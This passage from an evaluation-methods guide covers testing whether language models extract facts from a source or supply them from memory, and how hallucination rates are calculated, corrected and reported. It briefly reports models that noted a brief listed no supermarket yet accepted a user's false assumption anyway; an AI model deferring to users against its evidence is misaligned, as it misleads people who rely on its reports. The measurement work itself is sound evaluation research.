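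The levels in the table are rough. Two annotators scored 73 conclusions, agreeing exactly on 58% and to within one point on 96%. One of them confirmed only 62% of the conclusions the judge marked 3 or higher. Large differences between systems are safer to rely on than the levels themselves.

Part of the problem was that the systems hadn't read most of their sources. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match the strength of their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. For Sonnet 5, the documents alone reduced it only to 51%, and the instructions alone to 44%. This result is better than the one from Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt. Newer models may follow such instructions better, or specific advice about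 calibration may work better than a general warning against mistakes.

### Tests for interpretive claims

An easy way to find questions that require interpretation is to ask the model each question repeatedly. Long and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer each question five times, combined the answers, and then repeated the process. Across the 17 questions, disagreement between the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.85 with disagreement between AI and humans. The researchers suggest adding definitions and examples to an unstable question and running it again. If the answers become consistent, the wording was ambiguous. If they keep varying and the source supports each of them, the question is probably open to interpretation.

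Getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that the source supports it. A model that always associates electric buses with emissions will attribute the same motive to the council every time. Unstable answers may also be inventions, so someone still has to compare them with the source. The test works less well on reasoning models such as GPT-5. Long and colleagues found these models more deterministic, and users can't adjust their randomness.

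Another approach is to give the extractor separate fields for the quotation, the inference and the assumption that connects them, to show where the text stops and the inference starts.

| Inference | Quotation | Assumption needed | Safe to assume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council's new buses have no exhaust | "electric ones" | Electric buses have no exhaust | Yes |
| The council wanted to cut emissions | "replaced 40 diesel buses with electric ones" | Councils buy electric buses only for that reason | No |
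| The electric buses raised ridership | "Ridership rose 6 per cent over the next year" | Nothing else could have raised it | No |

Software can check the quotation by matching it against the source text, which leaves the reviewer to judge the assumption. If the form has no inference field, the model can only enter an interpretation among the facts.

Separate fields can flag an inference for checking, but they can't show that it is sound. A genuine quotation may also mislead by leaving out words such as "denied that". A stated assumption doesn't establish how the model reached its answer, because the model may have written it afterwards to justify a guess. *EVADE* cites earlier work in which GPT-3 wrote fluent explanations that didn't always match the label they were meant to explain.

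For labels that describe a whole passage, such as its sentiment, Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, proposes working backwards. A model labels a passage y, and then writes N new passages from the label and a broad description of the original's subject, length and style. If the label captures what matters, the new passages should resemble the original. The score is the average similarity:

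τ = (1/N) × [sim(y, ŷ₁) + … + sim(y, ŷ_N)]

Here ŷ₁ to ŷ_N are the new passages, and "sim" compares numerical representations of two texts' meanings. Hansen sets a threshold by generating passages that have the label by construction and calculating the same score for each. The test rejects the original label if τ falls below the 5th percentile of those scores.

Hansen adds two conditions so that a model can't simply confirm its own mistakes. When the model labels a passage it wrote from a given label, it should recover that label at least 90% of the time. Passages written from different labels should also be dissimilar.

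In trials with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the test rejected a label that wrongly described a bank's filing as discussing investments. Simple labels of positive, neutral or negative passed for all five trial passages. On a five-point scale, the model recovered "mostly negative" from its own passages only 5 to 7% of the time, which suggests the category was too vague to use. The test also rejected some sensible labels, so failing it doesn't prove that a label is wrong.

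The condition about dissimilar passages looks too weak. Hansen describes setting the threshold by repeating the same comparison with new passages for the same two labels, so nearly any pair should pass. "Negative" and "mostly negative" passed for the bank filing with an average similarity of 0.639, even though the real filing's similarity to the "negative" passages was only 0.620.

A bigger problem for extraction is that a passage written from a label can resemble the original even if the original doesn't support the label. For example, a model asked to write about a council that wanted to cut emissions might well describe it replacing diesel buses with electric ones. That passage would look very much like an original about the bus replacement, so the motive could pass the check even if the original doesn't support it.

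## How can a test tell whether a model read a fact or remembered it?

If a model reads the bus passage, which never mentions exhaust, and returns "Electric buses have no exhaust", it has supplied the fact from its training. A rater who knows about buses may not notice, much as annotators didn't notice that "the 2014 shortlist" for the Booker Prize relied on outside knowledge.

A careful rater can still catch that claim by looking for its support. A claim that the passage does support is harder to judge. Suppose the extractor fills in "electric" as the type of new bus. It may have read the word, or it may have assumed that a council replacing diesel buses in 2019 would buy electric ones. The output is the same and correct either way, but a model that assumes will be wrong about a council that bought something else. Published test material makes this problem worse. Long and colleagues left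 GPT-5 out of a comparison because it had probably seen the answers in training.

To tell reading from remembering, a tester has to alter the document so that the two produce different answers.

### Three tests on the bus passage

Each row below gives a version of the passage's first sentence and asks for the type of new bus. "Telvane" is a made-up word.

| Test | First sentence | Answer from reading | Answer from memory |
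|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | In March 2019 the council replaced 40 diesel buses with electric ones. | Electric | Electric |
| Changed-fact | In March 2019 the council replaced 40 diesel buses with natural-gas ones. | Natural gas | Electric |
| Fictitious-document | In March 2019 Orvenholt council replaced 40 diesel buses with telvane ones. | Telvane | Electric |
| Absent-information | In March 2019 the council replaced 40 diesel buses. | Not stated | Electric |

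In a **changed-fact test**, the tester alters one detail in the source text, and the extraction should change to match. Claims that depend on that detail should change too. For example, if the altered text says the council's new buses run on natural gas, the extraction should no longer include "The council's new buses have no exhaust."

The test is informative only if the model already remembers or expects a different answer from the one in the text. Changing 40 buses to 43 would mostly test copying, because no model can know how many buses an invented council bought. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) describes a check for this in which each question is asked with neutral filler in place of the document, and the item is kept only if the answer contains the true value and not the replacement. A model that answers "electric" without seeing the passage passes this check.

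*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) tests a way of loading documents into small add-on weights. It uses two altered copies of a document that differ in a single invented value, and asks the model the same question about each. If the answer matches the value in each copy, the document must have determined it. Another control pairs the question with a passage from an unrelated example. If the answer is still correct, it can't have come from that passage.

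The alteration also has to cover every mention of the fact. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) describes an automatic procedure that picks a replacement of the same type and similar length, then substitutes it everywhere the original appears. That works for a name, but if the passage also described the 40 buses as "two fifths of the fleet", replacing the number would leave the fraction unchanged.

Exact text matching is the safest way to score the answers. Aggarwal et al. (2025) found in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* that an LLM judge's own factual knowledge could skew its verdicts. For example, a judge may mark "natural gas" wrong because its own answer would also include "electric".

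In a **fictitious-document test**, the tester invents the names and facts so that memory can't supply the answer. As a control, the tester also asks the questions without the document, and the model should then do no better than chance. The test can also reveal where a claim came from. If a model adds "Electric buses have no exhaust" to the original passage but adds nothing similar when the buses are called "telvane buses", the word "electric" probably prompted the addition. A good score shows that the model can answer from a text when it has no memory of the facts, but it may still rely on memory when the facts are familiar.

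In an **absent-information test**, the tester removes the requested fact, and the right answer is "not stated". The tester also has to remove anything that would let a reader infer the fact, such as a later mention of charging points at the depot. *DTBench* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) requires "NULL" whenever a value is missing or the document doesn't determine it uniquely. In one example, a text describes the graphics hardware of only one of two processors, and the extractor must not assign those details to the other.

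The form needs an option for information missing from the source, because a model that could only answer "yes" or "no" would have to invent something. A prompt for hospital discharge notes in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) offers "not_documented" where possible and reserves "no" for notes that explicitly deny a condition.

The test also needs questions that the document does answer, or a model could get full marks by always returning "not stated". *ExtractBench* gives credit for a blank when the document has no value and counts it as a miss when the document has one. An invented value lowers both precision and recall.

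### Paired factual and fictitious documents

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, combined fictitious documents with questions about absent information. They wrote 12 questions for each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme. They then made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing the names, numbers and dates but keeping the sentences and questions.

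After the replacements, totals still had to add up, events had to stay in order, and lifespans had to be realistic. The researchers also searched the web to confirm that the invented names didn't exist. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations and 15 people checked them, which took about 200 hours. Nearly half of the questions and answers needed human correction.

The pairing is important because an earlier benchmark, CofCa, had used different questions for its real and fictitious documents. Models scored lower on the fictitious ones, but those questions may simply have been harder. MemoReason compares each question with itself:

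Δᵢ = (average score on the ten fictitious versions of question i) − (score on the factual version)

If a model answers the factual version and eight of the ten fictitious versions correctly, Δ is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. A question's difficulty affects both scores, so it largely cancels out in the subtraction.

Questions whose answers the document states outright are the closest to extraction. When the replacements changed the answers to these questions, all nine models scored 1.9 to 9.3 percentage points lower on the fictitious versions, and the drop was statistically significant for six. On questions that required arithmetic or other reasoning, the drop was 6.5 to 8.1 points and significant for all nine.

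Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accuracy, 95.7% on factual documents and 92.3% on fictitious ones. That gap of 3.4 points is a large relative increase in errors, from 4.3% to 7.7%. A small gap also doesn't show that a model reads well, since Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of only 1.4 points but was right just 76.9% of the time on fictitious documents.

Tests on famous subjects probably overstate how well a model will extract from documents it has never seen. Memory may not be the reason, because invented names may be harder to reproduce. When the replacements left the answer unchanged, accuracy on stated-answer questions fell by at most 3.3 points, so unfamiliar surroundings alone seem to do limited harm. Most of the difficulty came when the answer itself was new, which fits either explanation.

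Tighidet and colleagues also found that wrong answers on fictitious documents were rarely the real-world ones, which made up at most 1% of errors on stated-answer questions and 3.2% on reasoning questions. They conclude that models seldom just recite a stored answer, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because every name in those documents had changed, leaving few cues to the original. When the researchers replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell as the share replaced rose to about half, then partly recovered as it rose further. These mixed documents, which were the hardest, are more like a changed-fact test.

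Questions about absent information gave no clear result. On the simplest ones, six models were better at refusing to answer when the document was fictitious and three were worse, all by 3 points or less.

### Judging origin separately from correctness

A tester can't alter every document that a system processes, but can instead label the origin of each claim in the system's ordinary output. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) did this for places in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi. Each model received a brief of figures calculated from open map and population data, such as the number of residents, buildings and shops within walking distance, and answered three questions about the place.

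A judge first decided whether each claim could have come from the brief alone, then whether it was correct, which gives four categories. The shares below come from adding up Perez's published counts, which cover 22,095 claims from sixteen model configurations.

| Origin | Correct? | Perez's label | Example from the bus passage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Yes | Brief-true | The council replaced 40 buses in March 2019 | 65.8% |
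| Source | No | Brief-false | The council replaced 60 buses | 15.7% |
| Outside | Yes, or defensible | Recall | Electric buses have no exhaust | 13.5% |
| Outside | No, or unverifiable | Hallucination | The council wanted to cut emissions | 5.0% |

A test of truth would count the brief-false claims and the hallucinations as errors, 20.7% of the total. A test of extraction would also count the recalled claims, raising the error rate to 34.2%. The choice matters for good models too. Gemma 4 12B with reasoning off would have an error rate of 7.2% on the test of truth and 14.1% on the test of extraction. Perez allowed the models to use general knowledge where the brief was silent, so recall wasn't a fault in that study. It would probably be rarer if the models were told to report only what was in the source.

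The share of brief-true claims ranged from 39% for Llama 3.2 1B to 88% for Gemma 4 12B with reasoning on. The smallest models also wrote some of the longest answers, so they have an outsized effect on the totals in the table.

Claims drawn from the source are hard to distinguish from claims drawn from outside knowledge. The judge, Claude Fable 5.1, gave the same label as a human annotator on 85.0% of 2,203 claims (a kappa of 0.685). The largest group of disagreements, 88 of 330, concerned general remarks such as "convenience stores offer limited fresh produce", which the human attributed to the brief and the judge attributed to outside knowledge.

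The labels also describe where a claim could have come from, which may not be where it did. If a model states the population of central Paris from memory and the brief gives the same figure, the claim still counts as brief-true. Only changing the figure in the brief would show that the model had relied on memory.

Perez tested whether models would keep to the brief under pressure by building a false assumption into the last question. The Chicago question included the assumption that there were supermarkets within an easy walk, although the brief listed none. Llama 3.1 8B twice reported that the brief listed no supermarket, then accepted the assumption in eight of ten runs. Across all the models, the average score for resisting the false assumption was 65% of the maximum in Chicago, 43% in Paris and 14% in Hanoi. In Hanoi, the user claimed that hardly anyone lived in a busy tourist district,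 which was easier to argue from the data.

This measures deference to the user more than memory, but a field name can create the same pressure. For example, "Amount saved by the switch" presupposes that the council saved money. An absent-information test should include some fields like that.

### How much evidence comes from extraction itself?

Most of the evidence comes from question answering, where the model gives one answer at a time. Fewer experiments cover extraction, where the model often fills in dozens of fields at once.

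The most common test is to ask a model for information that the source doesn't contain. Guo and colleagues generate documents from finished tables, so they know the right value for each of 8,811 cells, including the empty ones. They report that current models still have trouble with faithfulness, reasoning and conflicting evidence. A study of fine-tuned models on legal text also includes requests for absent information. For handwritten forms, *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) reports that the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised 93% of the empty fields and invented values for the other 7%, though in some of these it may have misread stray marks as writing.

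Changed-fact tests on extraction are rarer. *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals* (2024) applies the idea to relations between people, places and organisations, but reports results for a specialised extraction model. *DeVisE* (2025) has 166,731 altered clinical notes, each differing from its original in one detail such as age or heart rate. The notes test how medical models respond to the change, but they could also test whether a model extracts the changed value. Altered documents need checking. In DeVisE, a language model identified the vital signs to replace, and people had to correct the roughly 5% it got wrong.

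Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, tested a different sort of memory. A model might label "London" as a place because the name and label often appeared together in its training data, so they replaced the usual labels with arbitrary symbols such as A and B. They conclude that the models' ability doesn't come merely from memorised pairs. However, a model that has memorised that London is a place can still give it the new symbol for places. A sentence about the writer Jack London would better test whether the model had used the context.

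When a model invents a value for an empty field, the value alone doesn't show whether the model remembered it, guessed it or misread the source. For now, the clearest estimates of what memory contributes come from question answering, and they may not apply to long forms.

### Training a model not to remember

Aggarwal and colleagues found that models with better recall of facts were often worse at following a text that contradicted those facts. If memory interferes with reading, one response is to give the model less to remember. *Faithfulness-QA* takes another approach, using documents with changed facts as training data to teach models to follow the text in front of them.

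In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text without names. A program replaced the name of each person, place, organisation or product with a placeholder such as PERSON184 but left numbers and dates unchanged. Each name kept the same placeholder throughout a document. A model trained this way can learn how biographies are written without learning where Barack Obama was born. When the model is in use, the same program masks the names in the input and restores them in the output.

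For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary models of the same design on the unmasked text. These are the accuracies of two models, one of each kind and each with 1.7 billion parameters, on two sets of factual questions.

| | Ordinary model | Trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no evidence supplied | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| LAMA, evidence supplied | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| SQuAD, no evidence supplied | 27.5% | 1.9% |
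| SQuAD, evidence supplied | 49.8% | 56.7% |

The masked model could recall almost nothing but used supplied evidence better. In a separate test where the models could search Wikipedia, the share of unsupported answers on one question set fell from 21.5% to 13.2%.

The main drawback of such a model is that it is of little use when the evidence is missing or the search fails. It also loses knowledge that a reader may legitimately use, such as the link between the green jacket and the Masters Tournament. Suppressing recall this thoroughly seems to require training from scratch, though most of the improvement in reading does not require it. When the researchers continued training an ordinary model on masked text, its accuracy without evidence fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, but its average score on factual questions with evidence rose from 43.1 to 46.8, close to the 48.1 of a model trained on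 masked text from the start.

All of these models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text. Even the better one in the table scored only 56.7% on SQuAD when given the evidence. It is unknown whether a large, capable model would gain as much.

Masking names wouldn't prevent the exhaust claim either. "Electric bus" isn't a name, so the model could still learn from its training text that electric buses have no exhaust.

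### Is a model wrong to doubt an altered document?

Altered documents are unnatural, and a model that discounts them may be reasoning well. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) told models, for example, that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and then asked whether heavy rain helps cacti to grow, a question that might make a person hesitate too. When the premise contradicted what the models had learned, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Yamin and colleagues suggest that later training, which rewards answers that agree with known facts, may be partly responsible.

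But this task is harder than extraction, because the model has to accept a false premise and then combine it with true background knowledge. An extractor only has to report that, according to the text, heavy rain makes deserts expand, which it can do without treating the claim as true. If a value looks wrong, the extractor should enter it as written and flag it in a separate field, because silently correcting it would hide a possible error from the person who most needs to know about it.

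Doubt that comes from the documents themselves is different. In another example from Guo and colleagues, a patient admitted on 14 June has a discharge date of 20 May in one record and 20 June in another. Choosing June is good extraction because the admission date rules out May. If May were the only discharge date on file, the extractor should report it and flag the conflict with the admission date.

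The objection does apply to careless tests. A question such as "What buses did the council buy?" could be about the world rather than the passage, so the prompt should ask what the passage states. Alterations should also be believable. *Understanding QA generation* (2026) describes changing only the last digit of a year, which would turn March 2019 into March 2016. But a wrong digit can look like a typing error, and models tend to correct typing errors as they copy.

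Fictitious documents and absent-information tests mostly avoid the problem because they don't contradict what the model knows, so they are worth running alongside a changed-fact test. A model that returns "electric" when the passage says the buses run on natural gas may have doubted the passage. If it also returns "electric" when the passage gives no type, doubt can't be the explanation.

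## How should a hallucination rate be calculated and reported?

A hallucination rate is a fraction whose numerator is the number of unsupported claims. Studies use different denominators, and the choice can change the rate more than tenfold.

Suppose an extractor fills in the same 20 fields for each of 100 documents. The documents give values for 1,600 of the 2,000 fields and leave out the other 400. The extractor returns 1,460 values for fields that the documents cover and 40 for fields that they don't. Ten of the 1,460 are wrong and all 40 of the others are invented, so 50 of the 1,500 returned values lack support. These 50 values are spread across 30 documents.

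| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per field on the form | 50 / 2,000 | 2.5% |
| Per claim returned | 50 / 1,500 | 3.3% |
| Per request for absent information | 40 / 400 | 10% |
| Per document | 30 / 100 | 30% |

People who will use the extracted values need the rate per claim. The rate per field is lower because its denominator includes fields left blank, so adding fields that rarely apply can make an extractor look better. The rate per request for absent information is the most useful for forms where most fields don't apply, and the rate per document shows how many records someone will have to correct.

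Most of a system's errors can come from requests for information that the text doesn't contain. *Demystifying Funding* (2026) classifies all 60 errors that its best system made on documents about UK research funding. In 47 cases the system returned a value where the right answer was null, and in only 4 did it miss a value that the text contained. The reported accuracy was 87.7%, so the system gave about 490 answers in total, and the 47 errors were nearly 10% of them. The error rate on requests for absent information must have been higher, because those requests were only some of the 490.

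### From claims to documents

Suppose that 2% of claims are unsupported and each document yields 20 claims. If errors are independent, the chance that a document contains at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

Therefore, about a third of the documents contain at least one hallucination, even though the per-claim rate sounds low. As with the ten-claim summary earlier, this figure assumes that hallucinations occur independently across claims. Without that assumption, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

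Real errors cluster. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests extraction from 100 synthetic documents containing about 144,000 values in total. One document is a set of investment filings in which a late amendment replaces all the earlier tables. An extractor that misses the note explaining this will keep the old figures and get 308 of 3,986 fields wrong through a single mistake.

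The 25 documents built around charts and maps have about 54 values each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 94.7% on individual values in this group. If errors were independent, only about 5% of such documents (0.947⁵⁴) would be perfect, but 64% were. The comparison is rough because the documents vary in length, but it shows why testers should count the documents with errors instead of estimating the number from the error rate per claim.

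Testers also have to decide what counts as one error. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) had models transcribe handwritten prescriptions into a table with seven columns per medicine. If a model invents a medicine and fills in the whole row, that could count as one fabrication or as up to seven wrong fields. The paper reports both the number of fabrications per run and a rate per field. It also counts invented medicines separately from invented clinic details, because only an invented medicine is likely to hurt a patient.

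### Why published rates can't be ranked

Studies differ in what they count as a hallucination (the numerator) as much as in the denominator. In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) asked 14 open models to pick out the phrases in a text that express emotion. They counted a phrase as a hallucination if it didn't appear word for word in the text, ignoring capitals and punctuation. On single sentences, the three highest rates were 16.3%, 15.2% and 12.3%, all from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

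Those figures measure only copying errors, so a correctly copied phrase never counted as a hallucination, however badly chosen. On longer passages, models reported emotional phrases in up to half of the neutral sentences. Hallucination rates were 5% or lower when models had to reproduce the whole text with the phrases marked. However, Sampath and colleagues tested that format only on models with at least 14 billion parameters, so the low rates may be due to model size rather than the format.

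Qiao and Dick (2026), in *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs*, use a different rule. They extracted specifications from 20 datasheets for electronic components and attached a reference to each specification. They count a specification as unfaithful if its own reference doesn't support it, even if another page of the datasheet does. By this measure, 98.8% of the specifications from their step-by-step pipeline were faithful, compared with 76.1% when the same model, GPT-5.4, processed the whole datasheet in a single request.

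The two methods were tested differently, though. In the pipeline, the program stored the chunk of text that the model had just read and used it as the reference. In the single request, the model had to copy out its evidence, and a specification failed if the quotation didn't match the datasheet exactly. Even the best models in the SafePassage study miscopied 5 to 10% of their quotations, so copying errors may explain part of the gap.

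A measured hallucination rate can depend more on the method of checking than on the model that did the extraction. In *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract triples of subject, relation and object from Volvo's annual report. An exact search failed to find 65.2% of the subjects and 22.5% of the objects in the passages they came from. After an LLM judge reviewed these failures, the rates fell to 1.6% and 0.24%. Most of the failures were harmless, such as a company's name in place of a pronoun. However, the researchers checked only ten of the judge's decisions, and the judge considered only whether the subject or object was in the passage, not whether the whole triple followed from it.

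Wesslund and colleagues also report "relation hallucinations", their term for relation labels that are not on a permitted list. The label "driven by" would count as one even if the passage contains those words. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system for collecting data on battery ageing, defines a hallucination more narrowly than most, as a value given for a field when no source states one. If the source does state a value but the extracted value is wrong, *BatteryLake* calls the error an "incorrect extraction".

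These rules give different results on the bus passage. Suppose an extractor returns five values. "Yes" means that the rule counts the value as a hallucination.

| Value returned | Not copied exactly | Source has no value for the field | Cited text doesn't support it | Whole source doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses replaced: forty | Yes | No | No | No |
| Buses replaced: 60 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
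| Reason: to cut emissions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fare increase: 6 per cent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buses replaced: 40, citing the sentence on ridership | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Rate** | **60%** | **40%** | **80%** | **60%** |

The rules based on exact copying and on the whole source both give 60%, but they flag different values. A model with a rate of 16% under one rule may therefore be better or worse than a model with 2% under another. Only testing both models on the same documents under the same rule can show which is better.

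The same rule for counting hallucinations can give different rates if its threshold is adjustable. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (the 2026 study) reports three hallucination rates for quotations that Gemini 2.5 Pro took from the text of climate papers. The rate was 1.44% when a quotation had to score at least 80 out of 100 for similarity to the paper, 1.04% when the threshold was 75, and 0.63% when it was 70.

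### Why omissions belong in the report

An extractor can lower its hallucination rate by returning less. The usual remedy is to report three figures:

- precision = supported claims / all claims returned
- recall = relevant facts correctly extracted / all relevant facts in the source
- F1 = the harmonic mean of the two, as before

Precision is one minus the hallucination rate per claim. The extractor in the opening example has a precision of 1,450/1,500 (96.7%), a recall of 1,450/1,600 (90.6%) and an F1 of 93.5%. Another extractor that returned only 100 values, all correct, would have a hallucination rate of zero, a recall of 6% and an F1 of 12%.

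In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) tested whether this matters in practice. Models received Formula 1 race data and had to explain decisions such as when a driver stopped for new tyres. Fixed rules had already derived the list of relevant facts from the data, so Santillana could measure recall as well as precision. These are the results for Portuguese.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per answer |
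|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

Grok had the highest precision but the lowest F1, while the least precise model had the highest F1. Grok led in precision by only 0.001, but its recall was much lower than Claude's. The ranking also depended on the language, since Grok had the best F1 of the six models in English. In a similar test on weather data, the most precise model was again not the most complete, though the margin was smaller because a forecast contains fewer facts to leave out.

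When a prompt told five of the models to state every fact they could support, their average recall in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. A drop that large is a reason to check the individual answers. Santillana mentions that failed scoring requests were at one point counted as zero coverage, which reversed a ranking until he reran them.

Precision also misses unsupported claims that the scoring program doesn't recognise. The program here recognised only certain types of claim, such as pit laps and finishing positions, so one model got a perfect score despite naming a driver who wasn't in its data and crediting him with a swing in the title race. Explaining race data also differs from filling in a form, where the fields define most of what counts as relevant.

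The list of expected facts has to come from the text the model received. *AutoOntic* (2026) examines a benchmark that supplies single sentences from Wikipedia but takes its expected facts from the full article. Recall was more than three times as high for facts the sentence supported as for those it didn't. With a list like that, an extractor can raise its recall by adding outside knowledge, so the score rewards hallucination.

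A complete list of facts is often unavailable, so Qiao and Dick compared their two extractions with each other. The pipeline's output fully covered 83.6% of the faithful specifications from the single request, while the single request's output fully covered only 10.5% of the pipeline's. This comparison shows which extraction is more complete, but not how much both missed. The result also depends on how finely one splits the facts. For example, the pipeline's total rose from about 12,400 to 17,400 after the researchers divided compound specifications.

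An LLM judge may not be a good substitute for a list. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that LLM judges tend to miss omissions in AI-written clinical notes.

### How many claims to check

Finding no hallucinations in a sample doesn't mean that there are none. If the true rate is p and claims are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 claims is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

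p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a sample of n claims contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the hallucination rate is about 3/n. A sample of 300 claims with no errors is therefore compatible with a rate of about 1%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 claims without an error. If the sample of 300 contains six errors, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

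These figures are too optimistic when several claims come from each document, because errors cluster. The formula used earlier for correlated judges also works for correlated claims. If each document supplies m claims, and errors within a document have a correlation of r, then n claims carry as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Take 300 claims from 15 documents, 20 from each, with a correlation of 0.1. They are worth about 103 independent claims, and the upper bound after a perfect result rises to 2.9%. In the extreme case, where every document is either all right or all wrong, the sample is worth only 15 claims and the bound is 18%.

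Taking one claim from each of 300 documents would avoid this, but raters would have to read 300 documents. A few claims from each of many documents is usually a sensible compromise. A sample without errors can't show how strongly errors cluster within documents, so the correlation has to come from an earlier test or a cautious guess.

When a sample does contain errors, the tester can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole documents, which keeps related items together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, does this with 82 papers. A program draws 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

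### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

Automatic checkers make it possible to cover far more claims, but they miss some hallucinations and flag some sound claims. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. The flagged rate is then

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

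Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. If a checker with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 5% of claims, the true rate is 0.03/0.83, or 3.6%. Out of 1,000 claims, 36 would be unsupported and the checker would flag 31 of them, along with 19 of the 964 supported ones.

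The correction also works for less accurate checkers. In the earlier example where gpt-6-sol flagged 321 of 1,000 claims, the formula recovers the true rate of 5%.

When hallucinations are rare, the estimate depends mostly on specificity. In the 5% example, lowering the sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.75 raises the estimate only from 3.6% to 4.1%. Lowering the specificity from 0.98 to 0.97 instead reduces it from 3.6% to 2.4%. At a specificity of 0.95, the estimate is zero because false alarms alone would account for all the flags.

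Testers estimate specificity from human labels, so they need plenty of supported claims as well as unsupported ones. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 4 of 200 supported claims. Its estimated specificity is 0.98, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.95 to 0.995, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 5.3%. Reporting only "3.6%" leaves out this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* includes it by redrawing the sensitivity and specificity at random in each round of resampling, which widens the final interval.

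*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, as it is for a checker that does little better than guessing. If a checker flags nothing, the true rate could be zero or the checker could be missing the errors, and *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that only human labels can tell these apart. The sensitivity also has to refer to the same unit as the flagged rate, because a checker's sensitivity for whole documents can't be used to correct its flags on single claims.

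A checker's error rates on one set of claims may not hold for another. In the study of clinical notes, judges' detections and false alarms were both much more frequent on real notes than on notes with planted omissions. Using one set of human labels to correct the hallucination rates of two extractors likewise assumes that the checker has the same error rates on both, which is doubtful if it shares a model family with one of them.

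Another correction starts from the human labels themselves. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (checker's rate on all claims − checker's rate in the sample)

Suppose people find 4% of a sample of claims unsupported, and the checker flags 6% of the sample but 5% of all claims. The method uses only the difference between the checker's two rates, multiplied by λ, to adjust the human figure. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4% − (6% − 5%) = 3%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

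### A staged check of 919,783 clinical notes

Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, ran checks that needed few resources on every extraction and reserved the more resource-intensive ones for doubtful cases. They used Llama 3.1 8B to find diagnoses of substance use disorder in notes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. For each note, the model could return a diagnosis in each of 11 categories, such as alcohol or opioids, or leave the category blank. The work had five stages.

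1. The researchers tried several prompts on 923 notes that experts had labelled, and kept the best one.
2. A program removed extractions that lacked any diagnostic term, such as "disorder", or contained a phrase such as "history" or "denies".
3. Another program compared the meaning of each remaining extraction with every stretch of the same length in the note, and removed it if the best match scored below 0.65.
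4. A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, judged extractions that had no matching diagnosis code in the patient's records. These came from 80,006 notes.
5. A clinical psychologist reviewed a random 100 of those notes.

The model returned 622,551 diagnoses. The rules removed 81,368 of them and the comparison of meanings removed another 9,457, together 14.59% of the diagnoses returned. The same removals equal 0.9% of the 10.1 million fields that the model could have filled in. Neither figure is a hallucination rate, because the rules also remove mentions of past disorders, which are in the note but irrelevant, and may remove sound diagnoses that contain an excluded term such as "treat".

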